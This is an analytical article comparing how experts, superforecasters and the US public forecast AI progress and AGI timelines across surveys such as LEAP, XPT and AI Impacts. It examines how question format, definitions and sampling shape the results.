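The public and experts differ most in their high estimates. For autonomous ride-hailing in 2030, the median expert's low and high estimates were 8 and 35 per cent, while the public's were 5 and 20. Delta rose from 0.12 for the low estimate to 0.26 for the middle one and 0.35 for the high one. Members of the public generally give narrower ranges than experts. Murphy and colleagues split the variation in forecasts into disagreement between people and the uncertainty each person expresses. Individual uncertainty made up 49 per cent of the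 variation among experts and 37 per cent among the public.

Superforecasters gave a lower forecast than even the public on driverless taxis, with a median of 8 per cent. But they expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45 per cent of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, compared with 25 per cent for experts and 15 per cent for the public. For 2027, the public's forecast on the drug question was higher than the experts', at 2.5 per cent compared with 1.6 per cent. Several experts explained their low early figures by noting that approval usually takes more than ten years, which many members of the public may not know.

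The next wave, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, produced similar results on new topics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024. Superforecasters expected 86 and the public 83.

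### Why the public is higher on the rapid scenario

In LEAP's first wave, the public's average for the rapid scenario was 26 per cent and the experts' was 23 per cent. Murphy and colleagues give 95 per cent confidence intervals of 25.5 to 26.4 for the public and 22.1 to 23.7 for experts, which look too narrow. With answers this spread out, a sample of 339 experts should give an interval of about 1.6 points on either side, rather than 0.8. A 3-point gap is still more than chance would usually produce, so the reversal needs an explanation.

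One possibility is the format. Participants had to divide 100 per cent among three scenarios, and someone with no idea how to do that might give each of them about a third. Suppose that three in ten members of the public did so and the rest answered exactly like experts. The public's average for "rapid" would then be:

0.3 × 33.3% + 0.7 × 23% = 26%

Someone without firm views might give low answers to the questions about quantities, because LEAP shows participants the current level where one exists. People who know little about driverless taxis, for example, could easily stay close to the 0.27 per cent they are shown. A lack of firm views could therefore raise the public's answers to the three-option questions and lower their answers about quantities. This explanation also fits the EEAI survey, which offered the same three options and in which the public was again a little above the experts.

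Other results give the format explanation mixed support. The public and experts gave much the same probabilities that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a question with no numerical baseline to hold answers down. That supports the explanation. But LEAP also asked participants to divide 100 per cent among six levels of impact that AI might have on society by 2040. An even split would give 33 per cent to the top two levels. The average expert gave them 32 per cent and the average member of the public only 22, so the public must really have expected less impact. If it also expects slower progress to 2030, the format would have to raise its figure for the rapid scenario by more than 3 points.

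Poor comprehension is another possible explanation. Murphy and colleagues tested it by looking up how accurate 832 of their public participants had been in an earlier study, which asked 24 questions about events less than six months away, such as Meta's share price on a certain day and how May 2025 would rank among the warmest Mays in the US. They then compared the more accurate half of these participants with the less accurate half on the 68 AI forecasts. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28 per cent of the forecasts and more on 22 per cent, with no clear difference on the other 50 per cent.

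The more accurate half of the public did not consistently expect more progress than the less accurate half, as it should have if carelessness or confusion explained why the public expects less than experts. This is weaker evidence about the rapid scenario, which supplied only one of the 68 forecasts, because a person can be good at predicting share prices and still misread a question about how a panel will vote. Skill did make some difference, since the two halves differed significantly in 50 per cent of comparisons and chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The four kinds of expert differed from one another in only 7.8 per cent of comparisons, although those groups were smaller.

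The third explanation is that the public believes AI will become very capable but doubts that people and firms will use it much. The scenarios describe what AI can do, while figures for work hours and taxi rides depend on adoption. Answers to the impact question seem to support this explanation. The public gave a higher figure for the rapid scenario by 2030 than for AI having an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution by 2040, while experts gave the rapid scenario the lower figure.

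If the public believed that AI would be capable but little used, its forecasts on three questions should have been the opposite of what they were. On FrontierMath, which measures only what AI can do, the public was 25 points below the experts. In 2026 the public also expected AI to manage day-long software tasks years later than experts did. But the public expected faster change than the other groups on at least one question that depends on adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each first be worth $10 billion. The public's median was the end of 2031, a year before the experts' and two years before the superforecasters'.

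The question format is the most plausible of the three explanations, perhaps combined with differing views of the panel, which the vote-share wording introduces. This remains an inference until someone directly compares formats for this question. For now, the public's higher figure is weak evidence that Americans expect rapid AI progress more than experts do, because many of the public's other answers suggest the opposite.

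### Impact by 2040

LEAP's six levels of impact are levels 5 to 10 of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster and writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Like the earthquake scale, it is roughly logarithmic, so each step up means a much bigger effect. Credit cards are at level 7, "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8, "technology of the century", and the printing press, agriculture and the Industrial Revolution are at level 9, "technology of the millennium". Level 10, the highest, includes the rise of humans.

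Of all LEAP's questions, this one comes closest to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. In the April and May 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expert gave level 9 a 24 per cent chance by 2040 and level 10 an 11 per cent chance, or 35 per cent in total. Superforecasters gave 23 and 8.5 per cent. These figures set a rough ceiling for 2030, because if AI has an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution by then, that effect will almost certainly still be there in 2040. The right figure for 2030 is probably well below 35 per cent, since firms and governments would have ten fewer years to adopt the technology.

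LEAP had asked the same question in the summer of 2025, so the institute could compare the answers of people who took part both times. It calculated each person's expected level, which is the average of the levels weighted by the probabilities that person assigned to them.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
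| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

In nine months, superforecasters closed about half of their gap with experts, while the public's gap with experts widened slightly. In the first wave, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level. By the spring, they most often chose "technology of the century" (43 per cent), and the share of experts choosing it had risen from 38 to 53 per cent. Wording is unlikely to have caused these changes, because the same people answered the same question.

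Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages don't show. While 74 per cent of people stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15 per cent went up by more than one level and 11 per cent went down by more than one. Some of that movement is probably noise, since few people can remember how they divided 100 per cent among six levels nine months earlier.

The public also seems to expect AI to change less, for better or worse, than experts and superforecasters do. Only 42 per cent of the public expected AI to have a good overall effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5 per cent of experts and 69.8 per cent of superforecasters. In the following wave, from May to June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median was 35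 per cent among the public, 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. Dislike of AI alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the public's lower forecasts of progress, since people who simply disliked it would be expected to give harm a high probability.

Even the experts do not equate rapid AI progress with a new industrial revolution. In its June and July 2026 wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how fast economies would grow in 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent that year, compared with about 2 per cent a year over the past two decades, and saw a one-in-ten chance of 10 per cent or more. Growth of 5 per cent would be remarkable for rich countries, but other countries have grown faster for long periods.

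### Dates for long software tasks and for AGI

Participants in the spring 2026 wave also forecast dates. One question, using METR's measure of task length, was when an AI model will first succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that would take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave an even chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

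The seven-year gap between the public and the experts is surprising, because the groups nearly agreed about the near future. When the survey opened in April, the best AI model could handle tasks of about 1.5 hours at that success rate. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

The public therefore expected the length to double in a little over eight months. At that pace, it would grow from 3 hours to 8 in about another year, around the end of 2027. The same calculation gives the second half of 2027 for the other two groups. All three groups chose later dates than their own near-term forecasts implied, by roughly a year for superforecasters, two or three years for experts and almost ten years for the public.

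All three groups may reasonably have expected progress to slow down, but the public's two answers are consistent only if progress almost stops after 2026. People who had never heard of METR could have answered the first question by adding a modest amount to 1.5 hours, and the second by choosing a year about a decade away because it sounded sensible. If so, asking for a date made the public look much further from the experts than asking for a length did.

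For its AGI question, LEAP required a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

A footnote in the institute's summary of the wave gives a second definition of AGI, as a system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best human is harder than beating a 90th-percentile professional, but a system could meet this definition and still fail in whole occupations. Readers could reasonably apply the summary's date of 2050 to either definition.

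On both questions, superforecasters expected AI to arrive sooner than experts did, although in the first three waves they had usually expected less progress than experts when the two groups disagreed. The three-year difference on AGI is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since the median expert's middle range ran from 2039 to 2065. The institute's summary gives no AGI date for the public, so the software question is better for comparing the three groups' dates.

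### Whether the AGI dates fit the rapid scenario

The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive before then, a 25 per cent chance that it arrives by 2039. Together these imply a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. But the median LEAP expert gave the same 20 per cent to the rapid scenario for 2030, both in the first wave in summer 2025 and in February 2026.

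These figures are hard to reconcile. The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the rapid scenario as AI that can "match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks". In that scenario, AGI would already have arrived or be very close. Even if progress is slower before 2031, AGI should still have some chance of arriving between 2031 and 2039. The probability of AGI by 2039 should therefore be clearly higher than the probability of the rapid scenario by 2030.

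Multiplying medians could be part of the problem, because the median of a set of products does not always equal the product of the medians. For example, three experts might answer as follows.

| Expert | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if it happens before 2100 | AGI by 2039 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |
| B | 80% | 40% | 32% |
| C | 30% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 9.5% |

The medians in the two middle columns match LEAP's, and multiplying them gives 20 per cent, but this group's median probability for AGI by 2039 is only 9.5 per cent.

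The error can't be large in the other direction, however. At least half of LEAP's experts gave AGI a 25 per cent chance or less of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives at all. Multiplying that by the probability that it does arrive can only reduce it, so the true median for 2039 is at most 25 per cent. It will be close to 20 per cent if, as seems likely, the experts who are most confident in AGI also expect it soonest. Correcting the error could therefore make the conflict worse but could hardly remove it.

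Differences in definition can explain more of the gap. LEAP's definition of AGI requires success in every office occupation, so falling short in just one would delay it. The rapid scenario only has to match the state of AI better than the other two scenarios do. The AGI question also requires a majority of the panel to agree that AGI has been achieved. If only 30 per cent are convinced, the AGI question doesn't count their votes towards a positive result, while a question about vote shares would record 30 per cent.

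How much work the definitions have to do depends on how likely AGI is in each kind of world:

chance of AGI by 2039 = (chance of rapid × chance of AGI if rapid) + (chance of not rapid × chance of AGI if not rapid)

The left side of the equation is 20 per cent. The table shows what a forecaster would have to believe about worlds without rapid progress for the two sides to be equal, first using LEAP's 20 per cent for the rapid scenario and then using the EEAI experts' median of 10 per cent.

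| Chance of AGI by 2039 if progress to 2030 is rapid | Needed chance if not rapid, with rapid at 20% | Needed chance if not rapid, with rapid at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 14.4% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

LEAP's figure leaves the forecaster with two awkward options. One is to say that AI which surpasses people at most things in 2030 has only an even chance of meeting the AGI definition by 2039. The other is to say that AGI by 2039 is very unlikely unless progress to 2030 is rapid. But most worlds without rapid progress follow the moderate scenario, in which AI in 2030 already completes almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days. A 2.5 per cent chance of AGI within the following nine years seems too low for such a world. The definitions could therefore explain the whole conflict, but only with fairly strong assumptions.

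The forecasts conflict much less if the chance of rapid progress is the EEAI survey's 10 per cent rather than LEAP's 20 per cent. A forecaster can then think AGI likely if progress is rapid and still give it a chance of 12 per cent or more if progress is not. This is some evidence that LEAP's figure overstates how likely its experts think rapid progress is, which would happen if many of them were estimating vote shares. The evidence is not strong, because the EEAI figure comes from a different sample with many more economists, who might also have given later dates for AGI.

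## Surveys that asked each group separately

Most comparisons of the three groups combine figures from separate surveys, one for AI researchers, another for superforecasters and sometimes a third for the public. 80,000 Hours, for example, compares the years by which five groups give AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving: 2026 for the leaders of AI companies, 2027 for Metaculus users, about 2029 for a forecasting team called Samotsvety, about 2032 for published AI researchers and 2047 for superforecasters. The superforecasters' date is about 15 years later than the researchers', but they made their forecasts in 2022, a year before the researchers did, and were forecasting a different event.

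### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The superforecasters' date comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered long-run risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants. They worked in teams and went through four stages of discussion. The organisers encouraged them to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

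Participants estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligent AI, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 27 to 32 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 12 to 15 |
| Domain experts (AI specialists) | 9% | 46% | 87% | 5 |

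The expert figures come from very few people. "All experts" includes specialists in other risks, and no more than 15 of the 89 answered. The median of five AI specialists is the third-highest answer. Even if the five had been a random sample, the median of all AI specialists would have a one-in-sixteen chance of lying outside the range of the five answers.

The median from such a small group can be unstable, as another question shows. During the tournament, five domain experts gave a median probability of 25 per cent that world output would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100. In a follow-up survey, 23 domain experts gave a median of 5 per cent. The 9 per cent figure for AGI by 2030 is therefore too unreliable to show how AI specialists differed from superforecasters. The direction of the gap is more credible, because Hadshar found that experts gave higher estimates than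 superforecasters on most of the tournament's questions, and that the two groups disagreed most about AI.

Making Bostrom the judge adds a requirement, since he must also be convinced that AGI exists. One team's summary of its discussion mentioned unknown obstacles to "AGI creation or Nick Bostrom Convincing", so at least some participants considered the two separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the question among those that will resolve in 2030.

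In the follow-up survey, from November 2022 to February 2023, participants also forecast advanced AI under other definitions.

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 (from the tournament) | 21% | 45.5% | 46% |
| AGI by 2070: cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or transforms the world as much | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| "Transformative AI" by 2070: world output grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
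| World output grows by more than 15% in a year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Superforecasters gave a lower probability to AGI by 2070 than they had given to Bostrom saying by 2050 that AGI exists. The follow-up question's stricter definition of AGI could explain the difference. So could the change in sample, since 78 superforecasters answered the follow-up and only about 30 answered the question about Bostrom.

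The last two rows describe the same growth, but the second allows 30 more years for it, so a consistent person can't give the second a lower probability. Yet every group's median was lower for 2100, by 0.8 points among superforecasters, 6 among all experts and 10 among domain experts. Each question had the same number of respondents. The words "transformative AI" apparently made extreme growth seem more likely, perhaps more so to experts than to superforecasters. If so, this is a differential framing effect, because experts were 12 points above superforecasters with one wording and 7 points above with the other. The evidence is only suggestive, because nobody assigned the wordings at random and the superforecasters' figure had little room to fall.

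Hadshar also reports an indirect estimate from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which projects when developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. With the superforecasters' forecasts about computing as inputs, the model gives a probability of about 3 per cent by 2030, compared with about 8 per cent in Cotra's original 2020 version.

All the tournament forecasts are out of date. Participants stopped updating them on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and superforecasters have probably changed their minds since. Superforecasters in the tournament also forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests: a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, expert-level questions, programming problems from job interviews, and learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge quickly. Their median date was 2060, and they gave a 5 per cent chance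 by 2035. A straight line between those points gives about 27 per cent by 2047. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute collected answers from LEAP's superforecasters that imply roughly 40 per cent by 2047 for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every office occupation. The newer event looks harder, so the change of definition should have lowered the probability.

### Polls of the public

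Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and published the forecasts in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. Respondents gave the probability that high-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that outperform today's median human at "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today", would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answers were 54 per cent by 2028, 70 per cent by 2038 and 88 per cent by 2068.

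The team fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, using the same method as a 2016 survey of AI researchers so that the results could be compared. The public's curve reached 50 per cent in 2026 and the researchers' in 2061. But the researchers had forecast the stricter AI Impacts version of HLMI, which covers every task rather than almost all of them.

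GovAI doubts, for two reasons, that the definitions explain the gap. The first is that the gap is too large. This is a weak reason, because AI researchers' own dates differed by 56 years depending on whether they were asked about all tasks or all occupations. The second is a pilot survey in July 2017, which GovAI says used the researchers' definition and still produced a median of 44 per cent by 2027. But the definition it quotes for the pilot, AI with "the intelligence of an average human being", is far easier to meet than the researchers' definition. Zhang herself told the Future of Life Institute that the higher bar for researchers might have caused some of the difference, though she still thought the gap was large.

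A comparison within the poll suggests a smaller gap. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering gave a median probability of 50 per cent for HLMI by 2028 and 73 per cent by 2068, which were 4 and 15 points below the medians for the whole sample. Most such graduates are not AI researchers, so the comparison is not conclusive.

Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, put the same question to experts and non-experts. He surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news site that publishes academics' work. He asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of HLMI, defined as a computer that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents could choose a year from a list running from 2025 to 2100, "after 2100" or "never". The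 median year for a 50 per cent chance was 2039 among the readers, 2061 among the AI experts and 2065 among the robotics experts. For a 10 per cent chance, the median was 2026 among the readers and 2035 among the AI experts.

Identical wording rules out a difference in definition, but the readers were not typical members of the public. Eighty-five per cent had a degree, and they found the survey through an article about an AI program that had beaten top poker players. The article also discussed a study of how many jobs machines could take over. It may have left readers thinking about AI's successes when they answered, and Walsh doesn't describe the experts being shown anything similar.

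The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey produced the earliest dates. Its 2023 supplement, reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), asked 1,099 US adults, balanced to match the census, how many years away AGI was. The median answer was two. The team left AGI undefined to capture what people understood by the term. Those understandings may have varied widely, since the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that 44 per cent of US adults had used AI minimally or not at all.

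The AIMS median also leaves out everyone who thought AGI would never arrive. If 30 people in 100 say "never" and the other 70 give dates, the published median is the date by which 35 of the 100 expect AGI. The median across all 100, the date by which 50 expect AGI, could be much later.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March 2026. It found that 17 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next decade, and 42 per cent expected a negative one. The question asked whether AI would do good, without specifying a level of ability or a date for reaching it. The result is still a useful check on comparisons between surveys. When LEAP asked the public a similar question that spring, 42 per cent expected a good effect over 20 years. The share of optimists differs by 25 points between the two surveys, although both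 describe the American public.

### Whether the public expects AI sooner than experts

In all three of the older polls, the public gave earlier dates than experts did at about the same time, which is the opposite of the pattern on most LEAP questions. The choice of experts explains part of the contrast. Walsh took his definition of HLMI from a 2012–13 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, whose 170 respondents gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by 2040. That is almost the same as his readers' date and 21 years before his AI experts' date. Müller and Bostrom's largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, where people tend to expect AGI early. The choice of experts can therefore move the date about as far as replacing experts with the public.

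AI researchers' median date for HLMI has also moved, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the latest one, so the public's forecasts could now seem late by comparison even if they haven't changed. The public doesn't always give earlier dates than experts, even when a question offers no information to guide the answer. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a 2024 survey in which AI researchers and the public gave the same median dates for AI having subjective experience, 2030 for a 10 per cent chance and 2050 for a 50 per cent chance.

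How respondents are recruited may also affect their answers. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares responses to the AIMS survey in late 2024 from a nationally representative sample and a "representative" sample from Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The two samples differed significantly on 82 per cent of the items. Sixty-four per cent of the Prolific sample had talked with an AI, compared with 29 per cent of the national sample, yet fewer of them believed that sentient AI already exists (11 per cent against 17). Differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI explained little of the gap in attitudes, so weighting would not have removed it.

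LEAP and the EEAI survey recruited their public respondents on CloudResearch Connect, a similar platform. If its users are also more sceptical than other Americans, that would help to explain why the public appears to expect fast progress in AIMS and slow progress in LEAP. The question format probably also contributes. People in the older polls gave a probability or a date with no starting figure to guide them, whereas LEAP often shows respondents the current level. The early dates are not good evidence that Americans expect transformative AI before experts do. Only Walsh compared the groups using the same definition of HLMI, and he did so nine years ago with readers who chose to take part.

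### Metaculus

Anyone can join Metaculus, and most users have not qualified as superforecasters, though its figures are often used in place of expert forecasters' in these comparisons. 80,000 Hours suspects that the users who forecast AGI are unusually interested in AI. In February 2026, these users gave AGI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, which implies roughly 30 per cent by 2030. Both dates were two years later than they had been a year earlier. Before that, the median had been falling for years, from 50 years away in 2020. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of questions showed a median of October 2032, little changed from February.

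80,000 Hours also treats the Metaculus question and the XPT's four-test question as having the same definition. They overlap, but Metaculus requires robotic skills where the XPT required playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge. XPT participants gave dates for a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance, but not for 25 per cent, so the 2047 in the list of five groups must be an estimate from the dates on either side.

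### The figures side by side

| Group | Date of forecast | Event | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conference authors (Walsh) | Early 2017 | Computers do most professions as well as a typical human | Year for a given probability | 10% by 2035, 50% by 2061 |
| Readers of a news site (Walsh) | Early 2017 | Same | Same | 10% by 2026, 50% by 2039 |
| US public (GovAI) | 2018 | Machines beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | Probability in 10, 20 and 50 years | 54% by 2028 |
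| Superforecasters (XPT) | October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | Probability by 2030, 2050 and 2100 | 1% by 2030 |
| Experts (XPT) | October 2022 | Same | Same | 3% by 2030 |
| Samotsvety forecasters | January 2023 | AI passes a Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | Probability by a given year | 31% by 2030 |
| US public (AIMS) | Mid-2023 | AGI, undefined | Number of years from now, without "never" | 2 years |
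| Metaculus users | February 2026 | One system passes four tests, including robotics | Probabilities over a range of dates | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Experts, superforecasters and US public (EEAI) | October 2025 to February 2026 | A panel most often picks the rapid scenario for 2030 | Probabilities for three scenarios | 10%, 10% and 19% |

The gap between the US public's 54 per cent in 2018 and the superforecasters' 1 per cent in 2022 does not by itself show that the public was far more confident, because the two groups answered different questions under different conditions. The public forecast what machines could do, while the superforecasters forecast whether one philosopher would make a particular statement. The forecasts were made four years apart, and their deadlines were two years apart. The superforecasters had months of discussion with their teams and an incentive to be accurate,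 while the public answered a poll. About 30 of the 80 superforecasters in the tournament chose to answer the question.

The 53-point gap combines all these differences with any real disagreement between the groups, and the two figures alone aren't enough to separate them. When both groups answered the same question in the EEAI survey, their medians were only 9 points apart. Some of the narrowing must come from superforecasters raising their forecasts since 2022. But the public's figure fell from 54 to 19 per cent during years of rapid AI progress, even though the deadline was two years later. A change in the question or the sample is a more likely cause than a sharp fall in Americans' expectations of AI.

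Forecasts can differ almost as much between two groups of skilled forecasters. Three months after the XPT ended, Samotsvety, a team with an excellent track record, gave AGI a 31 per cent chance by 2030, according to Hadshar. That is 30 points above the XPT's superforecasters. ChatGPT had been released in between, the two forecasts used different definitions, and Samotsvety's members had a much stronger interest in AI than the superforecasters did.

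A survey's answer format alone can make its results misleading. Walsh describes a 2016 poll in which Oren Etzioni asked 80 Fellows of a leading AI association when superintelligence would arrive. None chose "in the next 10 years", but a Fellow who thought it 30 per cent likely within a decade would still have chosen a later option as the best single answer.

On 31 October 2022, when the XPT forecasts closed, Metaculus users gave their version of AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2040, while the XPT's superforecasters put the four-test system at 2060. The definitions are close, and one XPT team considered its own question easier to satisfy, which should have made the superforecasters' date earlier. The difference in definition therefore can't explain the 20-year gap. The way each group made its forecasts might have contributed, but most of the gap was probably a real disagreement between superforecasters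 and a community that had chosen to forecast AI.

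## Randomised wording experiments in AI surveys

Randomly assigning each respondent one of two versions of a question isolates the effect of wording, which comparing separate surveys cannot do. AI Impacts has run such experiments on AI researchers since 2016. In its 2023 survey, changing only the question format moved the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 17 years.

Random assignment works because it makes the two halves of a sample alike. On average they hold the same beliefs and include the same mix of ages, countries and specialisms, so belief cancels out when an analyst subtracts one half's answers from the other's:

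difference between the halves = framing effect of version 1 − framing effect of version 2 + chance

Chance affects the result less as the sample grows, but even a large experiment measures only the difference between the two wordings. If one produces an average answer of 20 per cent and the other 10, the experiment can't show whether people really believe 20, 10 or something else. The result also applies only to the group that took part, so an experiment on AI researchers doesn't show how superforecasters or the public would have reacted.

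### A year for each probability, or a probability for each year

In the fixed-probability format, respondents say how many years it will be until the chance of an event reaches 10, 50 and 90 per cent. In the fixed-year format, they give the chance that it will happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Answers in both formats describe points on the same probability curve, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) found that the format changed the answers to every question about timing in its 2016 survey. Later surveys of researchers at leading AI conferences repeated the experiment.

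| Survey | Number who forecast HLMI | Time to a 50% chance under fixed probabilities, compared with fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | About 29% shorter |
| 2019 | 289 | About 43% shorter |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 50% shorter (17 years instead of 34) |

The figures for 2016 and 2019 come from regressions of the logarithm of the number of years, so the coefficients have to be converted into percentage changes. For the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a coefficient of −0.57 for the fixed-probability format and describes the resulting timelines as 57 per cent shorter. But e^−0.57 is about 0.57, so the timelines were 57 per cent as long, or 43 per cent shorter. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 17 to 61 per cent shorter. The same calculation for 2016 gives an interval from 1 to 49 per cent shorter.

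Zhang and colleagues warn that none of their regression results would remain statistically significant under Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when researchers test many variables at once. This matters less for question format than for the other variables, because respondents were randomly assigned a format and the 2016 survey had already found an effect in the same direction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found it again in a much larger 2023 sample.

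*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulates the raw answers from 2023, which also show the effect. Researchers who received the fixed-probability format gave a median of 20 years until a 50 per cent chance of HLMI. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years gave a median of 30 per cent, and their median didn't reach 50 per cent until the question about 40 years.

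The question format can outweigh the disagreement among researchers. Asked about automating the work of retail salespeople, the median researcher in the fixed-year half gave a 50 per cent chance by 2043. In the fixed-probability half, about 85 per cent of researchers expected a 50 per cent chance by that year or sooner, so a typical answer from the fixed-year half would have been unusually cautious there.

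Question format can also affect conclusions about whether opinion has changed. Zhang and colleagues contacted the 2016 respondents again in 2019 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Their combined date for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was statistically significant among those given the fixed-year format (p = 0.03) but not among those given fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). The sample is too small to put much weight on either result.

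Misunderstanding may cause a small part of the effect. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants gave probabilities that fell as the deadline moved further away, which is impossible for a cumulative chance. Seven of them gave fixed-year answers that added up to 100 per cent, apparently because they had divided the probability among separate periods. The organisers removed these answers, but they couldn't detect every such mistake. Someone who means 10 per cent in the first ten years, another 20 in the next ten and another 40 in the following twenty might write 10, 20 and 40, which looks valid, instead of the correct 10, 30 and 70. Such mistakes would make fixed-year forecasts later than respondents intended, though nothing suggests that they were common enough to double the time to HLMI.

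### From three answers to one curve

The headline dates from these surveys combine answers from both question formats. An answer of "20 years" can't be averaged directly with one of "30 per cent", so the analysts first convert each person's three answers into a full probability curve. The AI Impacts team does this in three steps.

1. For each respondent, a computer fits a gamma distribution. This is a family of curves often used for waiting times. Each curve starts at zero today, rises towards 100 per cent, and depends on only two numbers, a "shape" and a "scale". The computer chooses the two numbers that make the squared errors as small as possible. If the person's answers are probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, and F is the curve, it minimises (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))².
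2. The analysts average the heights of all the curves at each future year, giving both formats equal weight.
3. They read off the year in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

Suppose two researchers each gave the median answers for their question format in the 2023 survey. The fitted figures are approximate.

| | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years | Average of the two curves |
|---|---|---|---|
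| Answers | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 | – |
| Fitted curve at those points | 9%, 50%, 90% | 13%, 27%, 51% | – |
| Chance of HLMI by 2030 | 15% | 8% | 12% |
| Year of a 50% chance | 2043 | 2062 | 2050 |

The fixed-probability format produces almost double the estimated chance of HLMI by 2030 that the fixed-year format does. Averaging the two gives a figure that neither group's answers support. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues weighted the formats equally because they didn't know which was more accurate. The average is the right estimate of what researchers believe only if the two formats push answers in opposite directions by about the same amount. The pooled probability for 2030 is too high if the fixed-year answers are closer to researchers' real beliefs, and too low if the fixed-probability answers are closer.

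Fitting a gamma curve to the answers adds assumptions. The curve always approaches 100 per cent, so it cannot represent a respondent's view that HLMI may never arrive. The organisers of the 2023 survey recorded "never" as 100 million years. The early part of the curve matters more for 2030. The fixed-year questions started at ten years ahead, or 2033, so the half of the sample who were asked them gave no answer about any earlier date. Their probability for 2030 comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve.

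Adamczewski also objects that a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. One respondent gave the event a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98 per cent. This is partly because the squared-error rule treats a miss of 5 percentage points near 99 per cent the same as one near 50 per cent. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that match every answer exactly, the aggregate results hardly changed, so individual misfits seem to have little effect once analysts average hundreds of curves.

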